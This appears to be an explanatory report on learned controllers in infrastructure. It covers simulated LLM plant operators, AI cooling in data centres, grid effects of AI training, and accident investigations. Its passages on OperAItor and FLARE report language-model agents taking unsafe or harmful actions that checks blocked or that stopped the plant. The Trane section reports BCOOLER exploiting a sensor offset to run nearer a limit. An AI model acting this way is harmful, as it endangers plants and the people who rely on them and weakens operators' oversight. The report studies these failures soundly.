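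Some experiments show little because their baselines are easy to beat. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) reports that learned voltage controllers still work with 1% measurement noise, but it compares them with a grid that has no control, which almost any sensible voltage controller would improve.

The choice of reward also affects how a controller handles false or missing signals. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) compares four rewards for an RL agent that adjusts the settings of conventional controllers on a nonlinear plant. A reward based on a Lyapunov-like quantity, given only when a combination of current and accumulated error falls, produced the best resilience with low tracking error. Agents trained with two simpler rewards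 learned faster but were less robust.

However, one of their three resilience measures gives a score of zero to a controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy. The measure equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error after recovery to the mean squared error before the attack, with negative values set to zero. To score 0.9, a controller must have a mean squared error after recovery that is a tenth of its error before the attack, which is easiest if it was tracking badly to begin with.

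### Language-model agents as plant operators

The controllers described so far output numbers at a steady rate. A language model is too slow for most fast control loops, so researchers usually test it in the operator's role, where it reads alarms and decides what to change.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) put language-model agents in charge of fault recovery in a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Ordinary controllers keep running the eight basic loops, and 11 independent safety functions can override the agent. After a fault, the agent can, for example, start a standby pump or change a set-point. The study covers 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, and the plant stops in 18 of them if nobody responds.

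The study also compares ways of checking an action before the plant carries it out. A second call to the same model can review the action, a simulation can predict its effect over the next 30 minutes, or a set of rules can check the evidence, authority and procedure behind it. The rules can also be combined with a simulation as a final step. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

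| Model | No check | Model review | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

All four models did better than no response, and the checks made a large difference only for the smallest one. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two plant stops means little. In a separate series, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes during a fault. The plant stopped in nine scenarios with no check, five with either simulation or rules, and 11 with model review, where the model can repeat the error that produced its proposal.

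The study did not include a conventional automatic response. In the scenarios with a single failed pump, starting the standby pump was usually enough, and a fixed rule might have done this just as well. In four other scenarios, the condenser lost cooling, and none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its safe limits.

In some runs, the agent made things worse. When a drum in the distillation column began to leak, the unchecked agent lowered the drum's level set-point, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. In another run, the agent responded to a restricted gas vent by repeatedly cutting throughput and changing the pressure set-point. The drum ran low, which stopped the plant about 50 minutes after the vent fault ended.

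The results also leave out the agent's decision time, a delay that could destabilise the loop, because the simulation pauses the plant while the software runs. With the simulation check, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds per decision. The plant stops 414 seconds after a reflux pump fails, so even with an instantaneous alarm, an average decision would arrive only nine seconds before the stop. GPT-5 nano without a check took about eight seconds. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) tests agents on a small laboratory rig with two heaters and on a simulated copy. Its emulated system pauses for 30 seconds at each decision, so it too tests the choice of action without the delay.

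*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tests five open models on restoring power after a fault in a distribution grid. Protective equipment has already isolated the damaged section. Each model can request reports, inspect locations and close switches that supply customers from neighbouring lines. Its score, called *regret*, is 0 if it matches the best plan the researchers' search found and 1 if it does no better than doing nothing.

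Every model had a median regret of 0, so at least half of its episodes matched the best plan. Mean regret ranged from 0.08 to 0.15 because a small share of episodes went very badly. In the worst 5%, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model and close to 1 for the weakest. Conventional methods did better on average. With noisy reports, an idealised version of existing restoration software had a mean regret of 0.054 and a simple greedy rule had 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the best language model.

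A separate safety filter tested each proposed connection on a copy of the simulated grid before the connection was made. In the main trials, the models made between 0.16 and 0.21 unsafe proposals per episode, or about one every five or six episodes. Across the experiments, the filter blocked 15,706 actions, and replaying them showed that 15,142 would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. No unsafe action reached the simulated grid. These were ideal conditions, because the filter could read the grid's true state, while a utility's filter would have to rely on imperfect sensors and an imperfect model of the grid.

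The models were also sensitive to how the researchers described the task. Removing the procedural explanation from the instructions raised the regret of the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-3B, by 0.67, but slightly improved the performance of Llama 3.1-8B. Changes to the grid's topology, local generation and loading had no consistent effect. The "stale" sensor test never requires the agent to act on old data, because the simulator labels the readings as 45 minutes old but generates them from the grid's current state.

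Both studies used small models released in 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to larger, newer ones. Larger models don't always perform better, though. In FLARE, a model with 7 billion parameters beat models with 14 and 24 billion. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers 41 families of engineering tasks, reports that cheaper and open models still make substantial errors. Tests can also be wrong, so the paper recommends checking the task and its marking whenever every agent fails.

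### From the simulator to the plant

Schoellig and colleagues note that model-free reinforcement learning often takes place in a simulator because it needs so much data. Few owners would let an untrained controller train on a working power station. When a controller is trained in a simulator, any difference between the simulator and the real plant is model error.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's parameters between training runs so that the controller has to work across a range of masses, pump strengths, sensor errors and delays. This can help with the kind of fragility in Doyle's example, because a controller that tolerates only a 1% error in actuator strength will perform badly in many runs if training varies that strength by up to 10% either side of its nominal value.

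The plant may still fall outside the training range. In the delay example from the first section, a controller with a gain of 0.5 is stable for delays of zero, one and two steps but unstable at three, where the gain must be below about 0.445. Training on delays of up to two steps would not reveal the instability.

Even a condition included in the training range may have too little influence on the learned controller. Suppose 99% of training runs have no delay and 1% have a delay of two steps. Each run lasts ten steps, and the score is the sum of the squared errors. The gain with the best average score is about 0.72, but with a two-step delay, any gain above 0.618 makes the loop unstable. The higher gain still scores best because it improves the runs without delay, and the oscillations in the rare delayed runs have only ten steps to grow. Longer runs, or a score based on the worst case, would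 correct this.

Randomising the parameters also cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. In the Rohrs counterexample, the designer's model was 2/(s + 1), which never lags by more than 90° whatever values replace the 2 and the 1, so varying them would not have revealed the instability. Adding a random delay would have helped, since a delay of about 0.1 seconds produces the missing lag at the frequency where the real plant lags by 180°. An engineer can therefore use a crude substitute for some unknown dynamics, but has to suspect that something is missing.

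Much of the research on learned grid control leaves out the power-flow equations, simplifies the generators and ignores the electronics of solar and wind plants, according to Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha (2025) in *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems*. They warn that a controller trained on such a model might be unstable on a more detailed one. They use a more detailed simulator, with motor loads and solar and wind farms, for both an RL controller and a conventional design with a stability proof. Testing a controller on a more detailed simulator than the one it trained on can expose some structural errors before anyone connects it to a plant.

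The language-model studies have a related weakness, because an action that passes their simulated checks could still be unsafe on real equipment. In the chemical-plant study, the simulation that checks each action is an exact copy of the plant and starts from the plant's exact state. FLARE's simulator assumes that the three phases of the supply are balanced and omits short-circuit analysis.

Laboratory hardware has friction, noise and delays that a simulator includes only if someone programs them. However, these effects are specific to the laboratory rig, and a pair of small heaters has little in common with the pipes and valves of a hospital's cooling system.

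### Failure boundaries and failure rates

Simulators can provide strong evidence about causes because they can repeat the same fault exactly and change only the controller. In the leaking-drum scenario, the plant stopped 23 minutes earlier with the unchecked agent than without it, because of the change in set-point. Experiments can also show where a controller begins to fail. With exact measurements, the RL controller's success rate fell from 100% at a visible height of 0.8 m to zero at 0.7 m.

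Failure rates in service are much harder to estimate. Vyas and Mercangöz chose their 20 scenarios to cover different kinds of failure and did not sample them by frequency, so seven stops in those scenarios does not mean that the plant would stop after 35% of real faults. Real plants might have many simple pump failures and very few triple faults.

Experiments with few runs also cannot rule out rare failures. If a controller completes 250 independent test episodes without a certain failure, the failure could still occur in up to 1.2% of episodes, at the 95% confidence level, or about once every 84 days if each episode represents a day of operation. Showing that a failure happens less than once in ten years would take about 11,000 simulated days without one. A fast simulator could run that many, but the result would hold only for the mix of weather, faults and demand that its designers chose.

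These experiments mostly exclude rare cascades by design. FLARE's check blocks any connection that would overload a line, so the agent cannot start a cascade that way. In the chemical-plant study, a run ends when the plant stops, and the simulation doesn't include the customers, suppliers or neighbouring plants that the stoppage might affect.

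## Learning systems now running in physical infrastructure

As of late 2026, learned software controls cooling in data centres and commercial buildings and operates driverless taxis. Cooling has the most detailed public record, which covers savings, constraints and operating problems at real sites.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of direct physical control by software, which steers and brakes with no operator in the car. The National Academies call learned prediction of other road users' movements critical for self-driving cars. The taxis also depend on the infrastructure around them, as a stoppage in San Francisco showed.

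There is little public evidence that learned controllers are in service in power, water or flood control. The National Academies list uses such as anticipating electricity demand and managing levees, but only as potential benefits. The learned grid controllers in the previous section ran only in simulators. CybersecAsia, a trade publication, reports that utilities and ports in the Asia-Pacific region are rapidly adopting AI-assisted automation, but it doesn't specify how many or what role the AI plays. One of its examples, predictive maintenance, is usually used to advise operators rather than to control equipment.

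Data-centre operators are also wary of letting learned software control equipment. The Uptime Institute, which inspects and rates data centres, surveyed more than 600 operators. According to IEEE Spectrum, about one in three would trust AI to do so, and 14% would trust it to change equipment configurations. Software that chooses cooling set-points automatically is nevertheless on sale, and Uptime Institute (2025) names Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics as examples.

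### Google's move from advice to control

DeepMind and Google began with an advisory system. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommendations stayed within operating limits.

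In a test on a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%. Including electrical losses and other overheads, this came to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part of the PUE above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, the same reduction would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and cut total electricity use by 1.6%.

Evans and Gao published a plot of one typical day, in which the PUE fell when the recommendations were turned on and rose again when they were turned off. This is good evidence that the recommendations caused the drop, but one day is too short to show much about their effect over a whole year. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues later criticised the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

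Some accounts have exaggerated the result. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a 40% saving across Google's global fleet and a 15% improvement in overall PUE. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% improvement would give 0.95, which is impossible because a building cannot use less energy than the computers inside it.

Google's operators said that carrying out the learning system's cooling recommendations took too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the system carry them out itself at several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new system. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read the sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against safety constraints that the operators had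 written. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the local rules would take over. Google also gave up some savings by keeping the software within a narrower range of conditions than it might have.

Google's change to its data center cooling mainly removed a human step. Google called the new arrangement direct control, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the algorithm was managing cooling "all by itself". However, a local control system still stood between the software and the equipment, so the algorithm's role seems closer to choosing set-points than to operating the equipment directly.

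Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per ton of cooling rose from 12% to about 30%, relative to a historical baseline. The 30% can't be compared directly with the 40% from 2016, which was measured differently. Changes in weather or maintenance since the baseline period can also look like savings from the software. One operator praised the software for using winter conditions to make colder water, so the season probably affected the savings.

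It's also unclear whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't classify it that way without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, the DeepMind, Google and Trane paper, describes its reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Both systems predict the results of many possible actions and choose an efficient one that the constraints allow.

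### What went wrong in the trials with Trane

The paper on the trials with Trane reports operating problems unusually openly. Its controller, BCOOLER, cut energy use by 9% at a university's chiller plant and by 13% at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The paper mentions a few smaller, earlier live tests of reinforcement learning in buildings, which covered a single office room, one office floor, and the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses.

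Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the conventional program controlling the plant on alternate days. The team ignored the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This is a much stronger comparison than one with a historical baseline. Engineers had tuned the conventional program beforehand, so savings at an average plant might be higher. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was near capacity and there were fewer ways to run it.

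Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 commands, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. All of them obeyed 59 constraints on the commands. Ten neural networks then predicted energy use and whether the plant would stay within 24 limits on sensor readings. The more their predictions differed, the larger the safety margin BCOOLER required. It usually chose the combination with the best predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it tried a promising one whose effects were uncertain.

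The team could guarantee that BCOOLER's commands stayed within their limits, but not that sensor readings did, because that depended on correct predictions. BCOOLER kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional program did. It was also an adaptive controller. Its networks were retrained every day on the latest data, so its control rule could change from one day to the next.

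The conventional program had repeated many of the same commands throughout the training records, so networks trained on these records often ignored the commands and predicted from the plant's state alone. These networks had low prediction error, but BCOOLER couldn't use them to determine which command was better. Theory predicts this problem when a plant runs under a fixed rule.

The team found the fault by changing one command at a time and checking each prediction against a known relationship. For example, running two chillers at low load uses more power than running one. They then limited the networks' inputs to 50 of the 176 available sensor readings and trained only on data from BCOOLER's operation. They didn't use the conventional program's data, although there was about ten times as much of it, because its commands varied too little. The team accepted higher prediction errors in some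 of the new networks because those networks captured the effects of commands better.

Writing down the constraints was also difficult. Facility managers could recognise a violation, but they had never needed to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, so no command satisfied all of them, and others ruled out actions that the conventional program took routinely. Control also reverted to the conventional program if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. The research team and the building-management provider could also switch BCOOLER off, after which Trane had to turn it back on by hand.

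BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a faulty sensor. The thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F (about 7 °C). BCOOLER could therefore set the chiller to 47 °F and still get a supply reading of 45 °F. The paper counts this as an improvement, and the higher setting avoids unnecessary cooling if the supply thermometer is right.

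But this works only while the sensor error stays the same. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same set-point would produce supply water at 47 °F until BCOOLER adjusted it or handed back control. The paper's plots show a jump in readings after one such recalibration. If the supply thermometer was the faulty one instead, the water was already at 47 °F and no violation was recorded.

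### Later cooling systems

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021 in one data-centre region. The software chooses the airflow set-point, while the building-management system keeps the air within fixed limits of 18 to 30 °C and 13 to 80% relative humidity. Meta trained the software in a physics-based simulator, which could include conditions that had not yet occurred in the region. By September 2024, Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

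Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and let the software control equipment directly. It sets 11 fan speeds and 11 valve openings in a room with 11 cooling units. They trained it on historical records and built a physical symmetry into the model to improve its performance in conditions the records barely covered. Because safety violations were unacceptable in the commercial data centre, they did their fuller comparison with other methods on a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit.

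The experiments at the commercial site ran for 2,000 hours with no reported violations. This is encouraging, but if violations occur independently at a constant rate, the result is still compatible with a rate as high as about one every four weeks, at the 95% confidence level.

| System | What the software decides | Reported saving | Reported duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | recommendations to operators | 40% of cooling energy | plot of one typical day |
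| Google, 2018 | actions that local controls check | about 30% of energy per ton of cooling | nine months |
| Trane trials | set-points and equipment switching | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | three months per site |
| Meta | airflow set-point | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water | pilot since 2021 |
| Zhan and colleagues | fan speeds and valve openings | 14–21% of cooling energy | 2,000 hours |

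These percentages refer to different quantities. For example, supply fans are only one part of a cooling system. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may have little relevance to an operator's own site. It also says Google's 2016 figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

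Some of the expertise has moved to vendors. Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2016 and 2018 accounts, now runs Phaidra. Its page *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists CoreWeave, Aligned, Nvidia, Applied Digital and AirTrunk among the companies that have deployed its agents. This is the vendor's own claim, and the list does not show how many plants the software controls or how much authority it has.

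### AI training as a disturbance to the grid

Data centres that train AI models also disturb the grid that supplies them. Thousands of processors calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 processor's power draw falls by 80% almost instantly during these pauses. The combined draw of 50,000 such processors, each using roughly 700 watts before the pause, would fall by about 28 MW within milliseconds. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the largest swings at hundreds of megawatts within seconds, enough to cause large voltage deviations.

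The sites are also getting bigger. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts training campuses at 300 MW to 10 GW and reports that some sites of 2 GW are already partly running. It cites an official at Texas's regional reliability body who compared the campuses' load profiles to those of steel mills.

The frequency of the swings in load can matter as much as their size. Generators connected by power lines behave somewhat like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance they swing against each other, typically at 0.1 to 2 Hz, until damping stops them. A load that varies at the same frequency keeps the generators swinging. In a simple model with a damping ratio of 5%, a periodic push at the natural frequency produces a swing ten times as large as a very slow push of the same strength. The factor is 1.3 at half the natural frequency and 0.3 at twice the natural frequency.

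A software change can therefore create a grid problem. If engineers shorten each training step from two seconds to one, the swings in power draw move from 0.5 Hz to 1 Hz, where the grid may respond much more strongly. According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), grid-monitoring reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. No measurements from next-generation sites were public, so the paper modelled their power draw using earlier research and data from other high-performance computers.

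*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) uses power traces from real AI training and notes that fast fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz can occur during the high-power part of each cycle. It filters these out because it studies slow swings between generators. *From Barrier to Bridge* warns that fast oscillations can stress transformers and excite resonances in rotating machinery, so the filtered simulations leave out part of the risk.

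This *forced oscillation* differs from the unstable loops in earlier sections because the training job's schedule does not depend on the grid's behaviour, and the oscillation dies away once the job stops. Feedback instability can still arise inside the data centre, where power passes through a chain of converters, each with its own control loop. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) explains that these loops can interact and become unstable even when the outside grid is strong.

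Losing a data centre's entire load also disturbs the grid. *From Grid to Chip* reports that a drop of 387 MW in Ireland raised the grid's frequency to 50.341 Hz, at about 0.26 Hz per second. The initial rate is proportional to the lost load, so losing 1,000 MW on the same grid would raise the frequency at about 0.67 Hz per second. A loss of load in Virginia also raised grid frequency. In such events, the frequency changes far too quickly for an operator, or software that acts every five minutes, to respond.

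To smooth the swings, EasyRider adds capacitors and inductors to each rack to absorb the fastest changes, and batteries under feedback control to handle slower ones. The grid then sees a change spread over tens of seconds. Spreading a 28 MW drop evenly over 30 seconds means storing only about 120 kWh, roughly the capacity of one or two electric car batteries. But the equipment must absorb up to 28 MW at first, and a load that swings once a second goes through 86,400 cycles a day. Power capacity and wear are therefore likely to cost more than energy storage.

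A site could instead run filler calculations on its processors during the pauses, which needs no batteries but wastes electricity. If the pauses take up a fifth of the time and power normally falls by 80% during them, keeping the processors at full power raises their energy use by 19%.

The grid's own equipment can also correct the voltage, but *Switching-Reference Voltage Control* notes that responding to every large swing takes a lot of control effort, so it designs its controller around the alternation between high and low power instead of treating the swings as random disturbances. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) combines several kinds of energy storage with differentiable predictive control, a method that trains a controller through a model of the plant. If that model is wrong, the smoothing system could be fragile in the same way as other learned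 controllers.

### Missing failures and missing hours

Most public information about learned cooling comes from the companies that built or bought it. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) finds that few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and that those with experience withhold their results for fear of losing a competitive advantage. It attributes slower adoption to the lack of public case studies. Operators' expectations of AI also fell in 2026, with the share who saw a lower risk of human error as a benefit dropping 11 percentage points to 40%.

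Reports of near misses are especially scarce. Gasparik and colleagues wrote that Google's system was operating safely and dependably, but they did not say how often operators had switched out of AI control or how often the local checks had rejected an instruction. The Trane paper explains why BCOOLER lost control of the plant but not how many times. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate without those counts and the hours of operation.

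Selective publication can mislead readers even when every report is accurate. Suppose 100 operators each run a controller for 2,000 hours, and violations occur on average once every 2,000 hours. About 37 operators would see no violations. If only those operators published, readers would find 74,000 hours without a violation and might conclude, with 95% confidence, that violations happen less than once every 24,700 hours. The controllers would then look at least 12 times safer than they are. The real distortion could be much smaller or larger because the number of unpublished trials is unknown, and a missing report is not evidence of a hidden accident.

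Forecasts of disaster can be just as hard to check. In February 2026, the consultancy Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. According to CybersecAsia, Gartner made the prediction in a press release that did not fully explain its method.

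## Accident and outage investigations

Investigators start from a failure in a full-scale system, including the wiring, procedures and contracts that simulators leave out. They can establish in detail how one event led to another, but not how often that happens, because they seldom have records of the hours when similar equipment ran without trouble.

An adaptive or learned system was part of the control loop when the rocket plane X-15-3 broke up in 1967 and when driverless taxis stopped in San Francisco's streets in 2025. Investigators have not named a learning controller as a cause of three other recent failures in heavily automated networks: the blackout in Spain and Portugal, a sudden loss of data-centre load in Virginia, and an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

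Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies system safety, offers a way to compare such different cases in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. She treats accidents as failures of control across a whole organisation, whereas the usual approach looks for a chain of broken parts. She counts pilots, control rooms, company managers and regulators as controllers. Each needs a model of the process it controls and ways to sense what is happening, decide and act. An accident happens when these controllers together fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as keeping a grid's voltage below the level at which generators disconnect. This can happen even if every part works as designed.

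### The loss of X-15-3

A B-52 bomber carried each X-15 to 45,000 feet and released it, and the pilot then lit the rocket engine. At the top of the climb the air was too thin for the tail surfaces to work, so small rockets turned the aircraft. The tail surfaces became effective again during the descent, so the right control gains changed during the flight.

Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot could select. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, which compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a reference model and fed back the difference through a variable gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small.

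The MH-96 therefore ran with a gain margin intentionally close to 1, far below the recommended 2 to 5. (In the Rohrs counterexample, the gains drifted towards instability unintentionally.) This made the aircraft respond almost identically in nearly all aerodynamic conditions, and its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. But NASA also found that stray signals could reduce the gain at a bad moment. Sometimes the gain exceeded the critical value, and the aircraft's motions grew.

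On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams piloted the 65th flight of X-15-3. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the flight.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases X-15-3 and Adams ignites the rocket. |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system. Telemetry becomes noisy. |
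| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. |
| 10:31:34 | He switches his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots seldom used. |
| 10:31:40 | He rocks the wings for an experiment and banks further than planned. The nose starts drifting to the right. |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, the automatic feedback that steadies the aircraft. |
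| 10:32:51 | Ground control tells him he is over the top at about 261,000 feet. |
| 10:33:05 | He takes direct control of the small rockets with the left-hand stick. The MH-96 stays engaged. |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is a little high but in "real good shape". |
| 10:33:39 | Adams says the controls feel "squirrelly". |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends. |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin. |
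| 10:34:30 | After three turns, the aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive at 45 degrees. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and swings the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

A *limit cycle* is an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size, usually because some part of the loop has reached its limit. The MH-96 was known to produce one when its gain was near the maximum. As an aircraft falls into denser air, each degree of tail movement has more effect, so a gain that suited thin air becomes too high, and the MH-96 was supposed to lower the gain to compensate. But a control surface already moving at its maximum rate falls behind its commands, which adds destabilising lag to the loop.

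The arcing motor triggered the accident. NASA's managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they did not class it as critical to flight. Ground control could still have stopped the mission. Its telemetry became erratic a minute after launch, one controller noticed that the telemetered altitude and speed disagreed with the radar, and another reported a control problem. But the messages to Adams stayed encouraging, and two seconds after he reported the spin, ground control told him to get his experiment in and the camera on. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the signs of malfunction were clear.

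The original accident board had recommended screening pilots for vertigo and installing a heading indicator in the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They think he probably read the precision display as if it were in its normal mode.

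### Two reconstructions of the adaptive controller's part

Researchers have since simulated the flight, and they disagree about how much the adaptation contributed to the loss of control. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) relied on the radio transcript for lack of recorded flight data from the crash. It represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and entered a spinning dive, with the MH-96's gain in a limit cycle.

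Researchers who simulated the failure concluded that it had changed the aircraft's dynamics too much for the MH-96's gain adjustments to compensate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller whose stability proof accounts for actuators reaching their limits, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same failure and completed the manoeuvre.

NASA's later work gives more weight to the electrical system, the displays and the people. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) tried to settle the remaining questions about how the aircraft's systems failed. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and simulation to trace the loss of control to electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that both changed the aircraft's motion and misled the pilot.

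In this account, the MH-96 contributed to the accident at two points. Its design let an internal failure interfere with the pilot's control of the aircraft. After the aircraft had come out of the spin, the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed it. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched sticks, as he was supposed to.

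The NASA work has better evidence for the order of events. The simulation by Dydek and colleagues did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking, and the simulated aircraft never left the spin. An 80% loss of effectiveness could have led to a crash, but they do not show that such a loss occurred. They also claim that today's controllers would have flown every X-15 mission safely, a claim far too broad for a simulation of one assumed failure to support. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious and discusses how events "might have led" to the crash. Both groups agree that the MH-96 was in a limit cycle during the final dive.

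The accident is weak evidence about whether adaptive control was more dangerous than fixed gains. The MH-96 flew on 65 of the programme's 199 flights. If the type of controller had made no difference, the programme's one fatal accident would have had a 33% chance of happening on one of those 65.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point and left major junctions without traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-journey and videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

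Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the sequence. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many were dark at once that confirmation requests surged and became backlogged. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

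Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a fleet's cars normally send an average of 10 requests a minute at random times, and the staff can answer 20. Requests exceed 20 in only about one minute in 600, so the team looks amply staffed. If a power cut raises the average to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest request will wait 15 minutes for an answer. The staffing level was based on cars needing help independently of each other, but a power cut makes many of them need it at the same time.

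Another feedback loop may have made the delays worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. If one car must move before another can, answering the blocked car's request first frees neither. Smith labels this as speculation, along with the possibilities that the phone network had failed or that the cars rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports the claim that there was a backlog but does not describe how staff handled the queue.

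Waymo says it had its cars ask for confirmation as a precaution during early deployment, and that this worked in smaller outages. It kept the practice unchanged as the fleet grew. Stopping when in doubt also causes more trouble in a larger fleet. One stationary car is usually a minor nuisance, but dozens in the same district can block an ambulance. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, found the scale of the disruption concerning, according to a follow-up article by Fortune (2025).

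During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and expand its training for emergency crews. The software change should reduce requests for human checks, but it also means that cars will cross some dark junctions without one. Waymo has reported the number of successful crossings but not the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of cars that stopped, so outsiders can't judge whether the reduction in requests justifies the loss of those checks.

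Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that a learned component misread a signal or steered badly. The bottleneck was the people answering the requests.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by two people from unaffected countries. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore power fully, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

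The blackout in Spain was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. Part of the problem was that lines were carrying too little power, whereas in most earlier cascades lines tripped because they were overloaded.

Voltage on a grid depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power.

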